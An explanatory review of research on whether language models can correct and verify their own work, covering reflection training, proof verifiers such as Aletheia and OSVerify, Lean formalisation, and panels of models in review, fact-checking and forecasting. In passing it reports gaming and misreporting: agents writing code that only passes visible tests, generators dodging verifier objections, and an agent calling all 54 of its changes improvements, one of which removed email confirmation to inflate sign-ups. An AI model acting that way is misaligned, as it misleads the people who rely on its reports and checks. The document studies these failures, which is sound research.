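Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use its second attempt better. One early method is SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a version of it. After the model answers a question, whether rightly or wrongly, it receives a second prompt with a warning that the solution might contain an error and a request to correct it if so. Each attempt earns 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model loses reward by changing a right answer to a wrong one and gains reward by correcting a wrong answer.

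A model can also learn to repeat its first answer with only cosmetic changes. *PAG* (2025) describes this problem in SCoRe and proposes that the model first judge its own answer, then revise only if it judges the answer wrong. During training, the model learns both to judge and to answer.

Other researchers also see revision as a skill that needs its own training. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) started with models that were good at writing solutions but poor at revising them, and trained those models on first attempts paired with improved ones. A short review in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits the success of such methods mainly to feedback on whether the final answer was right. Training requires the correct answers, but the model can then revise without them.

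This weakens the claim that models cannot correct themselves, but it doesn't make an extra "check your answer" prompt a good default. Training a model on second attempts can also improve its first attempts, as *MM-ReCoder* (2026) found with models that turn charts into code, and better first attempts leave less to correct. Models that reason at length may also have corrected themselves before they reply, which Stav and colleagues suggest is one reason their strongest model gained little. On hard questions without answer options, Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 80.9% to 82.3%, while DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%.

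Zhang's results for reasoning models are mixed. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong maths answers but changed 31 right ones to wrong ones. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output gained 6.5 points on the same problems. But a token limit cut off about half of Phi's first attempts, and if the smaller model faced a similar limit, it may have gained only because the second pass let it finish. A fairer test would compare a second pass with more time to reason on the first, and would include the strongest models of late 2026, which none of these studies did.

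### What rereading can catch

Plain reflection is most useful for requirements that a model can check against the text, such as using the right format, answering every part of the question and including all the required items. In Madaan and colleagues' writing task, coverage of the required concepts rose from 29.0% to 49.7% over three rounds, averaged across three models, and more than half of that gain came in the first round. However, Huang and colleagues showed that stating the requirements clearly in the first prompt works better.

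Specific feedback also works better than generic feedback. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and 0% with none. A reflection prompt should therefore list what to check and tell the model to leave everything else alone.

Checking the format can keep a model from finding deeper mistakes in its answer. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) required Qwen3-8B, a small model, to assign each failed answer to one of five error types. In 96 of 100 first diagnoses, the model classified the error as a formatting error, even though many of the answers had deeper problems. It solved 38% of the questions this way and 50% when it could reflect in ordinary prose, a difference that could be due to chance.

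For the drug claim, rereading could catch a verdict that uses the wrong label or leaves out the supporting quotation. It is less likely to catch a verdict that treats a chance fall in deaths as a real one, because the model would have to make the same judgement it got wrong the first time. Prompting it to look for the margin of error might help, but the developer could have put that instruction in the first prompt.

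## What does an outside check add to a reflection loop?

An outside check gives a reflection loop evidence that the answering model could not get by rereading its own work. How much this helps depends on how often the check passes wrong answers. A program that tests or proves the answer can make the loop very reliable, provided it tests the right thing. A second language model makes more mistakes, and if the first model can keep trying until the second accepts, each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. In a Google DeepMind study of 700 open maths problems, the checking model passed 212 answers, and experts found fundamental flaws in at least 137 of them.

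### What each check establishes

The table ranks five kinds of check by how much a pass proves, starting with the strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Every step of the proof is valid | The formal theorem may not be the intended one |
| Test suite | The code works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Recomputation | The figures match their formulas | Formulas that answer the wrong question |
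| Retrieved source | The source contains the cited statement | The statement may be wrong or may not support the conclusion |
| Separate model with fresh context | Another model found no serious error | Errors that both models overlook |

The order is only a rule of thumb, since a careful search of the sources can be a better check than a suite of three tests. But proof checkers, test suites and recomputation use ordinary software, so a confident explanation can't change their results.

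A test suite covers only the inputs its author thought of, and an agent that can run the tests may write code that does little beyond passing them. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, cite SpecBench, a benchmark that compares coding agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The gap between the two rates grows steeply as tasks get longer.

Test results can also be more useful for choosing between answers than for repairing them. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) had a model write programs to solve grid puzzles, then ran each program on the puzzle's worked examples. With two guesses per puzzle, the system solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles. When the model could not revise programs that failed the examples, the score fell by only 0.75 points. Choosing the programs that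 did best on the examples achieved about 95% of the score that a perfect choice would have. A version that could also respond to failure by looking for a new pattern solved 67.25%, at about two and a half times the cost.

A genuine source can still lack what an argument needs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives an example from Rethlas, an agent that writes proofs and must quote every outside result in full. One proof relied on a theorem from a copyrighted book, so the agent cited a survey of the book instead. The survey's version of the theorem left out the part the proof needed.

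Rethlas also uses a separate checker. The agent that writes the proof keeps its notes and failed attempts, while the verifier starts fresh for every submission and receives only the draft and its references, so the reasoning that led to the draft can't mislead it. However, if both agents run on the same model, they may still miss the same errors.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Mathematical proof is a demanding test for a checker, because one bad step can invalidate pages of sound work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) introduced Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its reasoning model Gemini Deep Think. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a loop in which a generator writes a candidate solution and a verifier checks it in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. If the verifier finds the solution correct, Aletheia returns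 it. If the solution needs minor fixes, a reviser makes them and the verifier checks it again. If it has a serious flaw, the generator starts over. Aletheia can also report that it could not solve a problem, which saves researchers from reading hopeless attempts. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the generator, verifier and reviser all run on the same model.

Huang and Yang had already used a loop of this kind on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The title of their paper, which *MechMath* (2026) cites, describes the loop as a "model-agnostic verification-and-refinement pipeline" that won gold. A verification step checks a draft solution for errors, the model refines the draft, and developers can run the loop with different models. Olympiad problems suit such a loop because each one has a solution that a strong student can find in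 a few hours, whereas an open research problem may have no solution that the model can find.

Aletheia faced that difficulty in December 2025, when Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran it on 700 unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). These were all the problems then listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online catalogue.

| Result | Number |
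|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
| Of those, answers that experts could clearly grade | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Fewer than a third of the graded answers were correct. Excluding 12 ambiguous cases, Aletheia failed to return a correct answer to 625 problems, and its verifier accepted a wrong answer for 137 of them (22%).

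The verifier was still useful as a filter. Feng and colleagues could not have read answers to all 700 problems, and the verifier removed 70% of them. But they report no grades for the rejected answers, so we don't know how many of those were correct.

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Usually the wording was ambiguous, and Aletheia had not been given the website's definitions. For nine of the other 13, the solution was already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because that figure mixes new solutions with old ones and depends on the website's labels being right.

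Expert review was not always consistent either. When five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof for one problem, four accepted it and one rejected it for relying on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing the proof.

### What happens when the generator keeps trying

Retries can produce results like these even if the verifier is right about most individual answers. If a verifier passes 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one of 20 wrong answers.

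Suppose a system tries 100 problems. On 20 of them, each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, and the system cannot solve the other 80. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers, and the generator stops at the first accepted answer. The table shows the expected number of accepted answers when the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and when it accepts 1%.

| Attempts allowed | Right, 5% verifier | Wrong, 5% verifier | Right, 1% verifier | Wrong, 1% verifier |
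|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 18.9 | 52.4 | 19.8 | 14.8 |

With the 5% verifier, going from five attempts to 20 adds less than one right answer and about 33 wrong ones. After 20 attempts, 73% of the accepted answers are wrong, and even with the 1% verifier, 43% are. The system soon finds the right answers it can, and nearly all later acceptances are wrong answers to the hard problems.

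The same verifier would give much better results on easier problems. If the system had the same 50% chance of solving each of the 100 problems on every attempt, only about 5% of the answers accepted by the 5% verifier would be wrong, however many attempts the system allowed. A developer who tests a verifier on problems the generator can usually solve may badly underestimate how many wrong answers it will accept on harder ones.

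Real verifiers' errors are not independent. A verifier that reliably spots one kind of mistake will keep rejecting it, so extra attempts do less harm than these figures suggest. But a generator that receives the verifier's objections may learn to avoid those objections without fixing the underlying mistakes, which is a form of judge hacking.

Errors can also spread when later work builds on accepted answers. In Danus, another system in Liu's notes, several agents prove small facts and share them once a verifier accepts them. One five-day run produced 3,157 accepted facts, and the final theorem depended on 499 of them. If each accepted fact had a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 499 were right would be about 8%. Danus can withdraw a bad fact along with everything that depends on it, but an agent or a person has to notice the error first. Liu reports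 that Danus's verifier occasionally accepted false claims, which was one reason for building a stricter one.

### Proposing errors and validating them

That stricter verifier is OSVerify, which Liu helped to develop. It splits the job between two agents. A proposer divides a proof into parts and lists possible errors. A validator examines each suspected error separately and labels it not real, minor or substantial. The proposer can list errors that are doubtful because the validator filters out false alarms. The design also takes advantage of models being better at confirming an error than at finding one.

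Any verifier can avoid false acceptances by rejecting everything. The OSVerify team therefore let each method reject at most 5% of valid proofs, and measured how many invalid ones it caught. The table shows the results with gpt-oss-120b, which the team chose because the problems were hard for it.

| Invalid proofs rejected | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model as judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
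| Vote over 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so its lead does not come only from extra compute. The exact figures are less certain because the First Proof set, which uses problems from mathematicians' current research, has only 35 valid proofs. The 5% limit therefore allows a method to reject just one of them, and a different verdict on one or two proofs could change the score considerably.

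The best version of the verifier still accepted 37.7% of the invalid First Proof solutions. If its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of five wrong attempts about 91% of the time. A stronger model should do better, but even a much improved verifier can be unsafe in a loop with many retries.

OSVerify has found errors in real papers that other AI checks missed. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a draft proof about the Manin constant, a topic in number theory. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error in it. It also found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints in its case studies. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions survived. These cases show that OSVerify can find subtle errors, but not how often it misses them.

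The validator can also improve a debate. On Hard2Verify, multi-agent debate caught 71.2% of invalid proofs without rejecting any valid ones. When OSVerify's validator reviewed the errors raised in the debate, the figure rose to 80.8%. The debating agents were better at suggesting possible errors than at deciding which ones mattered.

### Checking a proof step by step

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (June 2026) required an agent to write out every step of a proof in more detail and state what justified it, rather than look for errors. The justification could come from earlier in the proof, from an outside result with a source or proof, or from routine rules of logic and algebra.

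Each step began as "open". The agent marked a step "verified" if its detailed version held up, or "flawed" if the agent could point to a specific error, which it then had to confirm in a second review. It accepted a proof only when every step was verified, and rejected it after five rounds without progress.

Sun tested the agent on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs, mostly from First Proof, and ran each method three times. The table gives the average number of errors per run.

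| Method | Invalid proofs accepted (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4 reads one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Step-by-step agent | 0 | 3 |

The step-by-step agent and the sentence-by-sentence reader each judged 18 of 21 proofs correctly. The agent accepted one fewer invalid proof and rejected one more valid one. That tradeoff is worthwhile in a loop with many retries, where false acceptances accumulate and a rejected valid proof gets other chances. The agent accepted none of the ten invalid proofs, but ten are too few to show that its false acceptance rate is near zero. An agent with a 26% rate would still accept none of ten about one time in twenty.

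All three false rejections came from assumptions that specialists usually leave unstated. Two of the proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The agent objected that the stated conditions allowed those entries to be zero, but experts assumed they weren't. When Sun gave the agent reference material for the third proof, the agent accepted the proof. A checker can therefore reject a good proof because it lacks background knowledge, and supplying that knowledge may help more than asking for another review.

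The advantage over a simple prompt is also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun just asked it to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects the model had seen material about these problems in training, but the experiment can't rule out that a stronger model no longer needs the elaborate procedure.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A formal proof checker such as Lean largely removes the risk of accepting an invalid proof. The proof must be written in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules. Retries then do little harm, because an agent can submit thousands of invalid proofs without the checker accepting one.

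But someone must first translate the theorem into that language, and Lean can't check whether the translation matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose a faulty translation is about every number that is greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers can be proved, and Lean will accept the proof.

*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work to reduce this risk. One agent translates the theorem, uses Lean to check that the translation is well formed, and compares its assumptions and conclusion with the original text. The formal statement then stays fixed, so the agents writing the proof cannot change it to make the proof easier. They may split the theorem into smaller claims, but only after proving in Lean that those claims together imply it.

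Lean could confirm the proofs produced by the system Chen and colleagues tested, but a model or a person still had to judge whether its translations into formal language were faithful. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all the system's formal statements compiled, but only about 57% to 62% kept the original meaning. The system proved about 83% of 248 theorems that were already in formal language.

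This also limits what Lean could have done for the Erdős project. On a forum for Lean users, Myers argued that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones, but would be much less useful for deciding whether a correct result was interesting (Myers and Asher, 2026). The 50 answers to unintended versions of the problems could all have passed a Lean check.

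Formal checking can still make human review much easier. OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force has a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines, but a reviewer can skip nearly all of them and study the theorem's statement and definitions. According to Liu, critics dispute, among other things, whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

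### Recomputing spreadsheets

Outside mathematics, a check can be exact in one part and unreliable in another. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, tested such a check in Leni, a commercial AI analyst made by Dastidar's company. In each of 400 spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook, and the spreadsheet program LibreOffice then recalculated every formula. A small model trained for the job compared the results with the instructions. If it found a problem, Opus tried to fix it, and the loop could run twice.

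Leni completed 91.25% of the tasks correctly, compared with 80.25% for Opus alone on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The recalculation loop added only 1.5 points of that 11-point gain, and the other 9.5 came from better prompts, tools and the rest of the system's structure.

The loop contributed little because it missed most errors. Of the 397 tasks it ran on, 40 contained a mistake. The small model flagged eight of those and raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. Opus repaired six of the eight. LibreOffice can calculate a formula's result exactly, but the model still has to judge whether that result is what the user wanted. Dastidar has not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause, so it is unclear how many the model missed because it misjudged this.

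Like plain reflection, such a loop helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Leni's loop met this condition because it raised no false alarms. If half of all false alarms had spoiled an answer, a false alarm rate of about 3.4% would have cancelled the gain.

The loop rescued six tasks when the small model checked Opus's workbooks against the recalculated values, but only two when Opus checked them itself. This fits the idea that models are too lenient with their own work, but it was a single run, and the small model was specially trained as well as independent. Dastidar did not test another company's general-purpose model, which could have shown whether independence or training made the difference.

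### Long loops that only seem to make progress

Leniency does more damage when an agent works for a long time and decides for itself whether each change is an improvement. Park and Choi tested this in July 2026 with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each change, a simulator that the agent could not access counted how many of a fixed group of simulated users would sign up.

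The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the first, a change was kept if the agent claimed it was an improvement. In the second, a stronger model decided after reading the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but it did not see the number of sign-ups. In the third, an outside evaluator kept a change only if the simulator's count of sign-ups rose. Each method had three runs of six changes, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

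| Who decides | Changes kept per run | Kept changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that all 54 of its changes across the experiment were improvements. In one run that relied on these claims, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer endorsements and an extra email field, and sign-ups fell to 91, although the agent had recorded six improvements in a row.

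The stronger model kept fewer harmful changes but also rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones. Its reasons were usually sensible, but the material it could read didn't show how the simulated users would respond. On a second task, success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. The same model made no mistakes on this task, while the agent's own verdicts were still wrong half the time. A separate model can therefore be a good enough check when the evidence is in the material it reads.

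The 0% for the simulator is true by definition, because that method kept only changes that raised the count. Three runs are also too few to establish the differences in final sign-ups. But the loop did not seem to need detailed feedback. When Park and Choi told the agent only whether they had kept each change, without the numbers, it still finished with 110 sign-ups on average.

A reliable measurement can also reward the wrong thing. In one run, the agent removed the step in which users confirmed their email address, and the simulator counted seven more sign-ups. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, and a real company might have preferred that decision.

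## How have panels of models done on practical judgements?

Panels of models have had mixed results on practical judgements. In forecasting, a team of the ten best bots roughly matched ten professionals in summer 2026. In peer review, eight models together scored papers about as well as two or three human reviewers. In fact-checking, a panel with specialised roles got fewer claims right than a simple vote that cost about the same. Panels tend to do best when their members are already good at the task and have different information.

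### Peer review

Scientific conferences make a useful test because they keep records of how people reached each verdict. Several reviewers score a paper separately, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss it, and a senior researcher called an area chair decides. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had models follow the same stages for 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. Their panels had up to eight models, each from a different family, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek.

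Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Human reviewers also share some errors, so the panel would probably be worth even fewer effective votes. The eight reviews combined also left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers had raised.

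After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's report on the study, *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Debating agents conform in much the same way. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the scores.

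Nine models then played the area chair. After reading AI reviews, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% after reading the human reviews. In one case, Newsroom America reports, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews. Review quality may not explain all of this gap, because the real area chairs had read the same human reviews. A model that follows those reviews will tend to reach the conference's decision whether or not it was a good one.

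Conference decisions are also an unreliable standard. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that the second committee did not accept 49.5% of the papers the first accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. A panel of models could therefore disagree with a conference and be right. The count of missed weaknesses is one-sided too, because it leaves out real problems that only the models noticed.

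Planting a known error in a paper gives a firmer standard for judging its reviews. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, added one methodological or statistical flaw to each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. Four models reviewed the articles separately, detecting between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The same models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews of the unaltered articles. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, so a panel's verdict would depend heavily on which models were in it.

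A majority vote is a poor way to pool reviews like these because it discards any flaw that only one reviewer spotted. Combining the reviewers' lists keeps that flaw, but the combined list soon gets long. Parsa and Rezaei (2026) encountered both problems in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*. On ten papers, independent samples from a model covered 44.9% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Removing duplicates and asking for new concerns in their place raised coverage to 78.7%, but took 3.6 times as many requests and 5.2 times as many tokens.

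But authors need a short report. An ideal choice of 32 concerns from a pool of 256 kept all of the pool's coverage, which was 79.3% when serious issues were given more weight. Selection methods that could see only the paper retained just 40% to 44%. The models could raise most of the right concerns but had trouble telling which ones mattered.

Some researchers are much more positive about AI reviews. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure the researchers could construct. The bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of those measures was ChatGPT's assessment of reviews by Claude Opus, and that the former editors who also compared the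 reviews hadn't read the papers as closely as a reviewer would.

The first objection is serious if models share preferences. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers agreed too much with one another, both on the same paper and across papers. It also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could raise the scores AI reviewers gave it.

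Asking authors to judge the reviews avoids having models judge models, although authors may prefer less demanding reviews. Li describes a survey at the AAAI-26 conference, which added AI reviews to about 23,000 papers. Authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones, but named weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and wordiness as the AI reviews' worst faults. A review can therefore be useful to an author and still be a bad basis for accepting or rejecting the paper.

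### Fact-checking on fixed evidence

Fact-checking is closer to the drug example, since both test a claim against given evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a larger model, repeated votes and several roles as ways to use extra computation on fact-checking. It tested them on 300 real claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. For each claim, every method got the same passages, some relevant and some written for other claims, and could not search for more. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information".

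In the method with several roles, called a Tribunal, an advocate and a challenger each propose findings for or against the claim and back them with quotations. Ordinary code checks that each quotation appears in the passage it cites. An auditor, which is not told which side each quotation was meant to help, then decides what the quotations establish. The code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's, and it works out the verdict from the admitted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

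In the table, a wrong decision is an incorrect verdict other than "not enough information".

| Method | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Wrong decisions | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 50 | 3,754 |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 28 | 3,824 |
| One judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 38 | 3,909 |
| Vote over five readings, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 49 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 36 | 17,244 |

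The vote, which shuffled the passages before each reading, got ten more claims right than a single reading. The Tribunal cost about as much as the vote and got 32 fewer right. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had got right. Its rules also made it nearly impossible to return "conflicting evidence", which was the right verdict for 45 claims.

The Tribunal worked better as a second opinion. Pavlíček and colleagues kept the small judge's verdict unless the Tribunal reached one of its own, and this combination got 195 claims right. The Tribunal corrected 16 of the judge's wrong verdicts and overturned seven right ones. The vote achieved almost the same result at a similar cost, so the roles helped no more than repetition did.

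The larger judges scored lower mostly because they were more cautious. Qwen 3.5 27B gave 30 fewer correct verdicts than the smaller Qwen model, and 28 of those 30 were on claims that the evidence supported, which the larger model often called unproven. It also made 22 fewer wrong decisions. A publisher that would rather leave a claim undecided than get it wrong might well prefer the larger model, despite its lower accuracy.

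Changing the auditor made little difference. When Gemma audited findings proposed by Qwen, the Tribunal's decisions were right 77% of the time, compared with 79% when Qwen did both jobs. The Tribunal's errors also overlapped with the single judge's as much as before. Every role read the same passages, and a different auditor may have had trouble with the same ones.

The models were fairly small and had their reasoning switched off, so stronger ones might use the roles better. The test also left out searching, which is a large part of fact-checking. In an earlier comparison on 100 other claims, Pavlíček and colleagues let the Tribunal search stored web pages. It got 36 right and the single judge got 39, although the Tribunal made about 13 times as many calls. Answering "refuted" every time would have got 60 right. All 22 of the Tribunal's wrong decisions were on claims the judge had also got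 wrong, so the extra roles were of little help on the claims where the judge failed.

### A simulated panel of doctors

In medicine, how well a panel does depends on what you compare it with. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, in which one language model plays five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the others' work. After each discussion, the panel asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis.

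The test used 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with the published diagnosis as the correct answer. The panel began each case with a short summary. Another model held the rest of the file and released a finding only when the panel requested it. The costs below are for visits and tests, not computing.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
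| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel of five | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Several such panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft reported that the panel was four times as accurate as doctors, but the doctors were generalists facing cases that would normally go to specialists, and they couldn't search for information or ask a colleague. Every patient also had a real disease, usually an uncommon one, so the test can't show how often the panel would diagnose something exotic in a person with an ordinary complaint.

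The panel was only 1.3 points more accurate than o3 working alone, a difference of about four cases, but it cut the cost of tests by 69%. The roles apparently made o3 much better at choosing tests but hardly any better at diagnosis. Combining several panels raised accuracy more, but there was no comparison with a vote over several runs of o3 alone, so it is unclear whether that gain came from the simulated doctors or just from having more answers.

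### Facts that only one agent knows

The fact-checking roles all read the same packet, and Microsoft's simulated doctors shared one case file. Discussion should be more valuable when each agent knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this based on "hidden profiles", a set-up from research on human groups.

In each of 400 episodes per model, four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates or investments. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

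Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. So the models could weigh the evidence, and the groups failed because the decisive facts either didn't come up or didn't outweigh what everybody already believed. Anthropic notes that people do this too.

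This is a good reason for developers to give one agent all the evidence whenever it fits. If the summary of the drug trial, the full report and the regulator's comments fit in one prompt, splitting them among different agents only adds the risk that the agents won't share the important parts.

Telling agents to trust one another more would be a risky fix. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy on the route decisions, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An instruction to listen to a lone dissenter would help in the hidden-profile test but hurt here, because the dissenter might be the liar.

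### Agents that review one another's bug reports

Looking for security flaws suits a group better, because each report can be judged on its own. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new. Anthropic compared this group with independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

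With Claude Mythos Preview, the group used 27 million tokens to find 266 vulnerabilities, or about 100,000 tokens each, and the independent agents used 6.5 million to find 21, or about 310,000 each. But the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and about half of the vulnerabilities the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the number of tokens used. The two methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so running both would have been worthwhile.

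Anthropic gives no figures for a group without mutual review, so how much the reviewing contributed is unknown. Unlike the independent agents, the group could also choose where to search and share tools, and it had a much larger budget. The agents' ability to specialise and pick promising places may explain most of the result. Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities in the same arrangement, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal.

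### Forecasting

Forecasting has the clearest standard of truth of all these tasks, because events eventually settle each question. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares its professional forecasters with bots, programs built around language models. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could very easily be due to chance.

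The bots had come a long way:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would be a tie. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the four seasons of 2024 and 2025, but in neither season of 2026.

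Wilson found that teams of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals. A large open tournament includes many weak entrants. Picking the best ten requires a record of past forecasts, which Metaculus has but most developers don't.

Although the teams tied, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The bot team also had the advantage of being picked from 274 bots, while the other team included all ten professionals, regardless of how well they did that season. Even so, anyone who wanted a forecast in summer 2026 could have expected about the same quality from either team.

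### Judging research proposals

On some judgements, a panel of models has very little to pool. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The labels were the preferences of experienced researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. *TASTE* kept only the judgements in which the researchers said they were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs. It estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels on those pairs 77% of the time.

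The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Voting can't bring judges like these up to the human level of 77%. If each is right 60% of the time, that would take about 13 fully independent judges, and a panel of current models is usually equivalent to only two or three.

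A developer who wants a panel to choose research the way experienced researchers do would currently get agreement close to chance. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, since nobody carried out both proposals in each pair to see which was more informative.

### What the better results have in common

Panels seem to do much better when the question is narrow. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also planted errors in real papers, then used a panel of models to decide whether a given review had caught a given error. One of the researchers made the same decisions for one astrophysics paper without seeing the panel's answers, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132. That is far better than panels do when they judge a whole paper, presumably because this panel knew exactly what to look for. In all five disagreements, the panel gave a review credit for catching an error and the researcher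 did not. A second panel was less reliable at judging whether a reviewer's complaints were false alarms, which requires knowing what is actually wrong with the paper.

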